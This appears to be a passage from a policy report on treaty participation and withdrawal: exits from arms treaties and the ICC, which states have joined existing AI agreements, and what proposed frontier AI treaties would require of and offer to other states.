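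Hungary fits the argument. It ratified the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court while it was an EU candidate, but did not make it part of domestic law. Mongolia may have had a different reason for not complying. It faced no comparable pressure to join, but in September 2024 it did not arrest Putin when he visited, despite the Court's warrant. Its government said it depended on its neighbours for energy. A state can therefore ratify sincerely and still break the treaty when compliance would anger a partner it relies on.

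### Leaving the weapons treaties

The states that recently left the weapons treaties had mostly complied with them. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million anti-personnel mines by the end of 2015. All six European NATO members that border Russia had joined the Mine Ban Convention, and five of them have now left.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
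| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

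Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions for similar reasons. Its parliament approved the withdrawal in July 2024, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had left that treaty before. As the only Baltic member, Lithuania had given up a weapon that Estonia, Latvia and Poland had kept the right to use.

Verdier's model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps to explain these decisions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it more dangerous for its neighbours to forgo weapons, while the reward for membership and the penalty for leaving hardly changed. Neither Russia nor the United States belonged to either treaty, so no great power had much reason to punish the states that left. Any arms agreement has this weakness if a feared rival stays outside it, and one on frontier AI probably would too.

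Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the Mine Ban Convention. It hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, and its government argued that the stigma against mines was worth preserving. The threat from Russia therefore does not fully explain why other states withdrew. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, so mines may be less useful there.

Ukraine could not leave because, under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Several members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

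### Leaving the International Criminal Court

In April 2025, during Netanyahu's visit, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced that Hungary would leave the International Criminal Court, saying it had become political. His first government had ratified the Court's statute, according to ČT24's *Budapešť zůstane v ICC, rozhodl maďarský parlament*. Hungary gave formal notice that June, so its membership was due to end on 2 June 2026.

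Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and his successor, Péter Magyar, had promised to stay in the Court. Parliament voted on 27 May to cancel the withdrawal, and the government notified the UN two days later, according to Ukrinform's *Угорщина відкликала повідомлення про вихід з Римського статуту* (2026). The withdrawal was four days from taking effect. Under the Mine Ban Convention's six-month notice period, Hungary would already have been outside for almost six months and would have had to join again. Gambia also cancelled its withdrawal from the Court in 2017, after a change of government.

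Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, three military-led states in the Sahel, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court immediately, calling it a tool of "neocolonial repression". But they did not give formal notice until nine months later, Niger on 18 June 2026 and the other two on 24 June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026). Because withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, they were still members in late 2026 and will leave in June 2027 unless they reverse the decision.

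Human Rights Watch points out that none of the three notices mentioned the growing criticism of atrocities by the governments' own forces. Fear of prosecution is thus a plausible motive, although Mali's departure will not stop the investigation that the Court opened there in 2013 at an earlier Malian government's request. The three governments had also turned from France to Russia for military help. Because their most important partner was now a state that did not support the Court, leaving would also do them less harm.

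The United States then tried to persuade the Court's members to leave. In July 2026 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat he thought the Court posed to American sovereignty, and said he would press every member to withdraw. By late November, four more states had begun to leave: Venezuela, Chad, Tajikistan and Naoero, the Pacific island state formerly called Nauru (van den Berg, *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*). The Court still had 125 members, counting these four and the three Sahel states.

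American pressure has the clearest link to Chad's decision. Its foreign minister said that a US official had asked Chad to reconsider its membership on 23 July, and Chad announced its withdrawal four days later, as Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reports. The link is weaker for two of the others:

- Venezuela gave notice on 24 July and accused the Court of bias against Africa and Latin America, according to Gamba (2026), in *Venezuela notifies UN of start of permanent withdrawal from International Criminal Court*. But its parliament had voted to repeal the ratification in December 2025, before the campaign began, and the Court had been investigating alleged crimes there since 2021.
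- Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November. The Court had criticised it in March for failing to arrest Putin during a visit in 2025. Tajikistan hosts a Russian military base and relies heavily on money that its citizens earn in Russia, so it had reason to leave even without an American request.

The campaign has so far had limited success. Excluding the Sahel states, only 4 of 122 members began to withdraw in its first four months, and at least one of them had largely decided to do so beforehand. In October the United States sanctioned the Court itself. It said that it expected allies "that rely on American servicemembers for their defense" to rein in the Court, in a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany and four other allies rejected the sanctions in a joint statement, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok*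 (2026). Issuing a statement is a small step, but these states depend on American protection and have remained members.

A great power can also weaken a treaty without persuading any state to leave. The Court's members moved their 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to 8. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) explains that the United States had sanctioned some of the Court's officials and that some delegates faced visa restrictions.

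*Principled and Pragmatic Exit* finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that are precise or that hand decisions to an outside body, while procedures for settling disputes may make exit less likely. The Mine Ban Convention is precise and the Rome Statute gives decisions to prosecutors and judges, so each has a feature linked to exit. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties adopted by overwhelming consensus are often more fragile than those that governments fought over. The Rome Statute fits this argument, since it was bitterly contested and has kept most of its members despite strong pressure, but a single treaty is weak evidence.

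### How exit affects other states

A state that leaves a treaty may find others less willing to cooperate with it. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* tests this using 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. Unilateral exits were rare, with 572 compared to more than 74,000 ratifications. The study focuses on 222 initial exits to separate the effect of one exit from the effects of later ones.

For each exit, Schmidt took the treaties the departing state already belonged to and counted how many of them other states joined each year. He then compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with similar states that had never joined it. His simplified example has two fellow members and four non-members. The figures are the average number of these treaties each state joined.

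| | Before exit | After exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both groups joined fewer treaties after the exit, so something other than the exit may have discouraged them all. The extra fall of 0.5 among fellow members is the estimated effect of the exit. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the exit, and in the real data they followed similar paths before exits occurred.

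In the real data, fellow members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state over seven years, relative to non-members. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not react. Withdrawals are public, so non-members should have reacted too if leaving simply gave a state a reputation for unreliability. Schmidt concludes that leaving a treaty damages relations with its other members.

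The effect was larger when a great power left or when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a much smaller effect of this kind. On this evidence, a government thinking of leaving the Court has little reason to worry about its trade agreements.

The results are a weaker guide to the mine ban, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt's main security case, France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces, also departs from the average pattern. Other NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for a few years, but cooperation had recovered by 1972. Fellow members may also be more forgiving when they consider an exit justified, as many of the Baltic states' allies probably do.

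Schmidt's measure covers other treaties that the departing state belongs to, so it does not show whether an exit makes outsiders less willing to join the abandoned treaty. *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt 2024) argues that the remaining members tend to reform that treaty to keep cooperation going, while negotiations elsewhere suffer. Other research cited in *Damaged Relations* finds that one state's exit makes further exits more likely. The 350 exits that Schmidt set aside seem to support this, since they outnumber the initial exits. But several states can leave for the same reason without imitating one another, as Russia's neighbours may have done in 2025.

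## Which states have joined the existing AI agreements

Governments have made several multilateral agreements on AI since 2023, but none limits the development of the most capable systems. Most are declarations, which states sign but do not ratify. The two treaties are a human-rights convention from the Council of Europe and an agreement to set up an international organisation in Shanghai.

| Agreement | Legal form | Who has joined | Status in late 2026 |
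|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Not in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | 38 states have signed; China and Russia have approved it at home | Still being set up in November |
| AI summit declarations | Not binding | From 27 states to more than 80, depending on the summit | No legal effect |
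| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Open to all UN members | Members of the panel appointed |
| Pax Silica | Not binding | At least 20 states and the EU | Working groups planned |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisation is separate from the European Union, though every EU member belongs to it. According to the Council of Europe, its members drafted the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico.

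The treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), consists mostly of general principles. Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights and must try to prevent the use of AI to undermine elections or the courts. They must assess the risks of AI systems repeatedly and consider whether to ban some uses. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain and get enough information to contest a decision. Each party chooses its own oversight body and reports to the other parties within two years of joining. The treaty does not provide for outside inspectors.

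The convention's exemptions cover much of what a frontier AI treaty would regulate. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train and internally test a very capable model mostly outside the convention's scope.

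Governments can also choose whether to regulate private companies by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU relies on its own AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. With this much flexibility, states have little need for reservations, and the convention allows only one, for federal states. By Spilker and Koubi's measure, the convention would probably count as a soft treaty, since it has no quantified targets and its disputes clause provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means of settlement.

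The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, followed by a wait of at least three months. Even if all four had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

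No EU member state has signed separately. Unless some do, the three required ratifications by Council of Europe members must come from the 15 other members that have signed. These include Britain and Switzerland. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have also signed, and their three ratifications would be enough to meet this part of the requirement.

### Reading the list of signatories

Many states missing from the list, including India, Brazil and Kazakhstan, have never had a chance to join, so their absence is not a refusal. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft the convention can sign it. Other states can join only after it is in force, and only if every party consents to inviting them.

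Excluding EU members, 30 states were eligible to sign, and 20 have. The other ten are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Turkey, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See.

This small group allows a rough test of the EU's influence on states that want to join it. Nine of the 30 states were official candidates for EU membership when the convention opened for signature, and seven of them have signed (78 per cent). Of the other 21, 13 have signed (62 per cent). Candidates were more likely to sign, as expected, but if one fewer had signed, their share would have been 67 per cent. The EU required Poland and other candidates to ratify earlier treaties, and none of these nine candidates has ratified the convention.

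None of the 20 signatory states had ratified by 23 October 2026, when the time since each had signed added up to about 33 years. If each state had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying per year, the probability of no ratifications would be about 3 per cent (0.9³³). With a 5 per cent chance, it would be about 18 per cent. Ratification therefore seems slow, although few governments ratify in their first year. Researchers also cannot yet calculate hazard ratios for these states, because they have no fast ratifiers to compare with slow ones.

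### The summit declarations

Governments have also signed a declaration at each of the international AI summits. These texts express shared intentions and create no legal obligations.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministerial statement) | 27 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
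| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Almost 90 states and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of signatories could have grown without governments becoming more willing to cooperate, because the later summits were larger and the subject changed. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley Park, while France and India held much larger meetings. The Bletchley declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The Paris statement gave more space to access, inclusion and sustainability, which more governments could support without agreeing on the dangers.

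In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry, and the United States did not sign the statement. Britain also refused, saying it was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Both countries had signed the Council of Europe's treaty five months earlier. The American reversal followed a change of president, but the same British government made both decisions.

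British officials denied that they were following Washington. But a government that wanted to stay on good terms with the new administration would also have given its own reasons, so Britain may still have declined to sign because it expected the United States to object. Dependence on the United States alone does not explain the decision, because Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on it at least as much as Britain does, and all four signed without it. Paris is also a weak test of what the United States could achieve by pressure, because Washington had made no public threat against states that signed.

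### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a panel of 40 scientists and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence about AI but cannot make rules. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Governments voted on the panel's membership in February 2026, with 117 in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

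The vote shows that few states follow a great power in opposing something that places no burden on them. Paraguay's president had aligned his government closely with the Trump administration, so its vote fits the idea that states follow a partner. But dozens of states that depend on American trade or protection supported the panel or took no part. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington, though small missions with too few diplomats also often miss votes. Voting on who sits on a scientific panel does not commit a state to the panel's findings, so it is an even weaker sign of support for a treaty than a signature.

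### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation's aim as promoting international cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

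The agreement is a treaty, but membership appears to carry light duties. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology and services among the objectives. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, adds joint research, education and help with coordinating national strategies. These all benefit members, and neither account mentions limits on what members may develop.

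The first signatories of the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization included 10 African and 12 Asian states, as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The entertainment site Supercar Blondie names all 29 in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and its list matches those totals. The signatories include several middle states, such as Indonesia, South Africa and Malaysia, and some that rely heavily on China, such as Laos and Cambodia.

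Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. A deadline or a planned ceremony explains signatures this close together better than imitation does. By November there were 38 signatories, all of which China calls founding members.

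China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), said that China was the first to ratify but described the organisation as still in preparation. The Russian government accepted the agreement by decree on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). China is the host and the depositary, so its early ratification is weak evidence of how fast the others will follow.

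The spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries and building their capacity. States might therefore join for training and technology, as developing countries seem to have done with environmental treaties that offered assistance. They might also join to please China. The two motives are hard to separate if China is also the state offering the benefits.

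### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. It is based on declarations, which need no ratification. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, wanted an alternative to the UN's approach to digital policy, which he thought encouraged states to wastefully duplicate one another's technology, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

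Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 states and the EU as members in June, including India, Argentina, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. It also reported that 35 countries had signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) also gives a total of 35 but describes the signatories as both states and industry representatives, so fewer than 35 states may have signed. It says that they "ratified" the declaration, but a declaration of intent cannot be legally ratified.

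The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), goes into more detail about what members should protect. The signatories promise to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies and plan five working groups. The declaration does not name China, but Beijing criticised "exclusive groupings" the next day (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026).

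Only ten states signed in San Francisco, half of those on the June list. The signing took place at a retreat for founders, and the ten were the nine states that had joined by January plus India, which was about to join. The other members may not have been invited to sign, so the low number may not show that a more demanding text attracts fewer members.

### Explaining individual choices

A government's decision to join one of these agreements shows only that it expects the benefits to exceed a very small burden. If the burden of joining is 0.2, for example, a state will join for a benefit of 0.3 or of 10. Its decision doesn't show whether it would join if the burden were 5, as it might be under a treaty with binding limits on frontier development. These decisions can still show which of the earlier explanations are at least plausible.

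Kazakhstan is the only state on both The National's list of Pax Silica members and the published lists of states that signed in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met executives of Chinese technology companies on the day of the signing, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The next day he praised China's leadership in a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

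This fits the idea that a state with ties to two rivals does well when both offer rewards and neither punishes it for dealing with the other. Kazakhstan did not have to choose between them, and China has even invited the United States to join its organisation, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. But any government that wanted foreign investment might have joined both, whether or not it depended on either power. Kazakhstan's position would be much harder if either power made membership exclusive.

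The United Arab Emirates has joined only the American grouping. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* lists data centres, high-performance computing and energy among the areas where the two governments hope to cooperate. The UAE needs American chips to become the centre for computing it wants to be, so it had much to gain from joining and a strong reason not to disappoint Washington. Its reliance on those chips may also explain why it is not among the known signatories of the Shanghai agreement, although it trades heavily with China. Its neighbour Oman, which has smaller plans for AI, did sign. However, the UAE has not publicly said that it refused, and it could still join.

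North Macedonia and Serbia are both candidates for EU membership, but they have made opposite choices. North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe convention on 8 May 2026, a week before the EU ratified it. Its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to national law, the news site Meta.mk reported in *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Before ratification, officials must compare the convention with existing laws, work that can delay a willing government with few lawyers.

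Serbia has not signed the convention but has signed the Shanghai agreement. It has close economic ties with China, including a free trade agreement, so a score based on all its partners might predict its choice better than EU candidacy alone. The hope of EU membership may also have little effect on a state that does not expect to join soon. Georgia signed the convention the day it opened for signature, then suspended its membership talks with the EU, and later signed the Shanghai agreement. This sequence suggests a change of partners, though the two agreements are compatible.

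Canada signed the Council of Europe convention on 11 February 2025, the same day it signed the Paris statement, which the United States did not sign. Canada was also not on The National's list of Pax Silica members. It therefore did not simply copy the United States, its most important partner. Canada had helped to draft the convention, so influence over the terms is a plausible reason for signing. However, the United States had the same opportunity to influence the terms, and it had signed the convention under the previous president.

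None of the explanations accounts for Mexico. It took part in drafting the convention and depends on the United States about as much as Canada does, so neither influence nor dependence explains why Canada signed and Mexico did not. No great power has publicly opposed the convention, and the EU, an important trading partner for Mexico, has ratified it. Domestic obstacles are also unlikely to have prevented Mexico from signing, because its Senate votes on a treaty only after the government has signed it. Mexico was willing to sign other texts on AI, since it supported the Paris statement. It may have given the convention a low priority, or preferred to wait until it had settled its own AI laws.

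## What proposed frontier AI treaties offer and ask of other states

Researchers have written detailed proposals for a frontier AI treaty that would require far more of members than existing AI agreements do. The proposals differ mainly in who would lead and what non-members would lose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a milder scheme that excludes military AI. An international organisation would certify states whose regulation met its standards, and certified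 states would refuse AI products from uncertified states. A third proposal, for a coalition of middle powers, does not rely on the United States or China at the start. Its members would use trade penalties to push other states into a verified halt.

| | US–China agreement | Certification scheme | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members must do** | Declare clusters of AI chips, admit inspectors, ban some research, control chip exports | License large models, AI companies and data centres; refuse uncertified AI products | Control exports of AI hardware and software, restrict outsiders' AI services, impose penalties together |
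| **What members receive** | Easier access to AI chips, for use under supervision | Access to members' AI markets; help with monitoring | More leverage over the leading states; retaliation spread across all members |
| **Who decides** | The US and China, each with a veto | A board with seats for states with and without frontier developers | Members follow triggers agreed in advance |
| **What non-members face** | No AI chips by default; sanctions or stronger action against dangerous projects | Loss of AI trade with members | Export controls, rising to economic isolation and, in extreme cases, force |
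| **How it starts** | The US and China lead and others join | A small group can begin and expand | Members reach 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |

### A halt led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft would affect even states that have never trained a large model. Each member would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule could cover a university's computing centre but very few individuals. The member would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to bring these clusters into declared facilities and send a register of the chips to a new international technical body. Inspectors could monitor the facilities continuously. Each member would also need a domestic agency to enforce a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable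 or much cheaper to train.

The figure of 16 is linked to the draft's limits on training, which it measures in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025, and would need permission above 10²². On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time needed to reach the lower limit is

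10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. The upper limit would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the size limit could therefore train a small model without permission, but would find it slow to break the outright ban.

A middle state with its own AI companies would give up much control. If a Brazilian company wanted to train a medium-sized model for Portuguese speakers, it would have to submit its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors from either country could refuse, and Brazil would have no such power over American or Chinese companies.

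The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which sets policy, approves inspections of suspected sites and can veto technical decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the rules faster, and expect that it might later admit other powerful states or those with particular leverage over AI. Until then, the council could invite other states to its debates without giving them a vote. Milewicz and Snidal's theory suggests that powerful and independent states would be reluctant to ratify terms they have so little chance to shape. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, which is a small compensation for the states left out.

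Members could keep using AI chips and buy more in return for accepting inspections. Chip sales would normally be approved for members but not for non-members. The draft copies this exchange from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but leaves out that treaty's exemption for the leading powers, so American and Chinese training would face the same limits as everyone else's.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment. Even a sale to another member would need the council's consensus, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

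Members could probably enforce an export ban on chips because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. This resembles the former American and Soviet near-monopoly on nuclear fuel. China is developing its own chip supply, but under this plan it would help enforce the ban. Taiwan is harder to include because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

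The ban would nevertheless do little harm to some non-members, because under the draft they could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors could check how they used it. Suppose a small state gains 10 from using AI and could get 9 of that through rented computers. It would lose only 1 under the ban, so it will stay out if the inspections and research controls required of members would reduce its gain by 2. If members also cut off rented computers and online models, a step Scher and colleagues consider, the state could lose almost 10 by staying out. It could still run downloaded models on chips it already owned, but chips typically last only a few years, so its losses would grow with time.

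### Certification backed by trade restrictions

The scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues might not require states to ratify a treaty. States would pass the necessary domestic laws, then seek certification from a new International AI Organisation, which could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership with companies. Its assessors would examine both the content of a state's laws and the state's ability to enforce them, so it would be harder to join without intending to comply than it is with most treaties. One of the models is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses how well countries combat money laundering and lists those that fall short.

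To qualify, a state might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The MIRI draft bans training above the same 10²⁴ threshold, whereas this proposal requires the developer to have a licence.

Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, although they would still have to punish violations themselves. This would help governments that want to join but lack the technical staff. States with leading developers would inspect their own companies, because foreign inspectors might learn commercial secrets. Other members would have to rely on those states' regulators and on the organisation's assessment of them. The board might reserve some seats for the states with the most advanced industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does, and others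 for states without frontier developers.

Certified states would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips and models to those states. Aviation already works similarly. China, for example, recognises a foreign aircraft's certificate of airworthiness only if the rules it was issued under meet international minimum standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to enforce these trade restrictions to keep its certificate. In the earlier pollution example, joining had a net cost of 5, and each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.5. If 12 members all enforce the restrictions, the outsider loses 6 by staying out, so it joins. If three of them keep trading with it, the loss falls to 4.5 and it stays out. Members are tempted to keep trading because the restrictions also hurt their own businesses, but they would be less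 tempted if they could lose their certificates. Withdrawals would also reduce the loss from staying out, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were simpler to enforce. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but usually cannot tell whether the designers of a car or a piece of software used an uncertified AI model. The protocol's members faced an easier version of this problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that banning such goods was not feasible. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to develop further.

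Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken the threat of exclusion. Suppose the best certified model is worth 10 to a state. If the best open model is worth 8, an excluded state loses only 2, but if it is worth 3, the state loses 7. Members could strengthen the threat by stopping their companies from openly releasing their most capable models, but this would take away models that states without frontier developers now get free, whether or not they join.

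Governments would also have to agree on what counts as adequate regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea include a numerical threshold. The certification scheme would leave states some freedom over their methods, so its assessors would have to decide whether very different laws achieved the same result. A state that failed certification could complain of political bias.

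*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes relying on export controls, which avoids some of these difficulties. The states that control the chip supply would form a Secure Chips Agreement and could withhold the best chips from "compute havens", countries that leave AI developers unregulated. Customs officials would not need to trace the use of AI in imported goods. However, only the few states that supply chips or chipmaking equipment would have much leverage.

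### A coalition without the United States or China

The middle-power proposal is for the case where neither the United States nor China agrees to stop racing to superintelligence. Middle states probably can't win that race themselves, and if they ally with one of the leading states, they have to trust it to control the technology and to respect their sovereignty afterwards. The proposal is that they form a coalition and try to stop the race.

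Members would adopt rules on chips, training and research like those in the MIRI draft. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then impose broad embargoes, and finally isolate it economically. They would agree in advance on what triggers each step and all act at the same time, which would make it harder for the target to single out one member for retaliation.

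The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. On 2024 figures, the EU and India together would just meet both conditions, with about 21 per cent of GDP at market exchange rates and 23 per cent of the population. Under this minimum participation rule, early members would not have to confront a great power before the coalition had some influence.

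But the rule would also help an opponent decide which governments to pressure. If the willing states together had 24 per cent of world GDP, the opponent could keep the agreement from taking effect by dissuading a single state with 5 per cent.

GDP and population are also rough measures of the coalition's leverage. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and the nearest equivalent for AI might be based on shares of the chip supply chain. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chip-making machines and memory that American companies need. A richer coalition without such suppliers might have to rely mainly on restricting access to its markets.

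A critic of the proposal objects that the United States could put pressure on members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. The proposal's defenders reply that the agreement could set very heavy penalties for defection, but concede that governments would still need to be deeply convinced of the danger. The shipping vote supports the objection, since several states changed sides after American threats. Heavy penalties might also discourage cautious governments from joining. According to the proposal, economic pressure would work best early on, because a state that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept even complete isolation for a while.

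### Sharing the benefits of AI

Proposed treaties are less precise about sharing the benefits of AI than about restrictions. Trager and colleagues think the organisation they propose, or a separate one, should help states get access to safe AI technologies. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article on benefits, but it only commits members to collaborate on measures to share them. A general promise to collaborate is worth much less as a side payment than the Montreal Protocol's fund, which had a budget and a known purpose that let a government estimate what it would gain.

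A treaty that halts progress also leaves less to share, because there are no new frontier models to give states access to. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements. Both could matter a lot to a dependent state, but it might be able to get them from a great power without a treaty.

Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and keep their leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors, rather than trying to develop frontier models themselves. A state that already has access through a bilateral deal with a great power would gain less from a treaty that offers the same thing. But if the great power made continued access depend on ratification, keeping the deal would be a reason to join.

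### Holdouts and cheaper AI

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter dangerous projects without worldwide membership. This is its reply to the common objection that states outside a halt would overtake those that stopped. If MIRI is right, the coalition would have little reason to offer side payments to states with few chips, unless those states became places to hide computing clusters.

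*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could each bring in their allies. This would be harder if frontier development spread to more countries or if fewer states sided clearly with either power. Some states already avoid taking sides. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both the American and the Chinese groupings.

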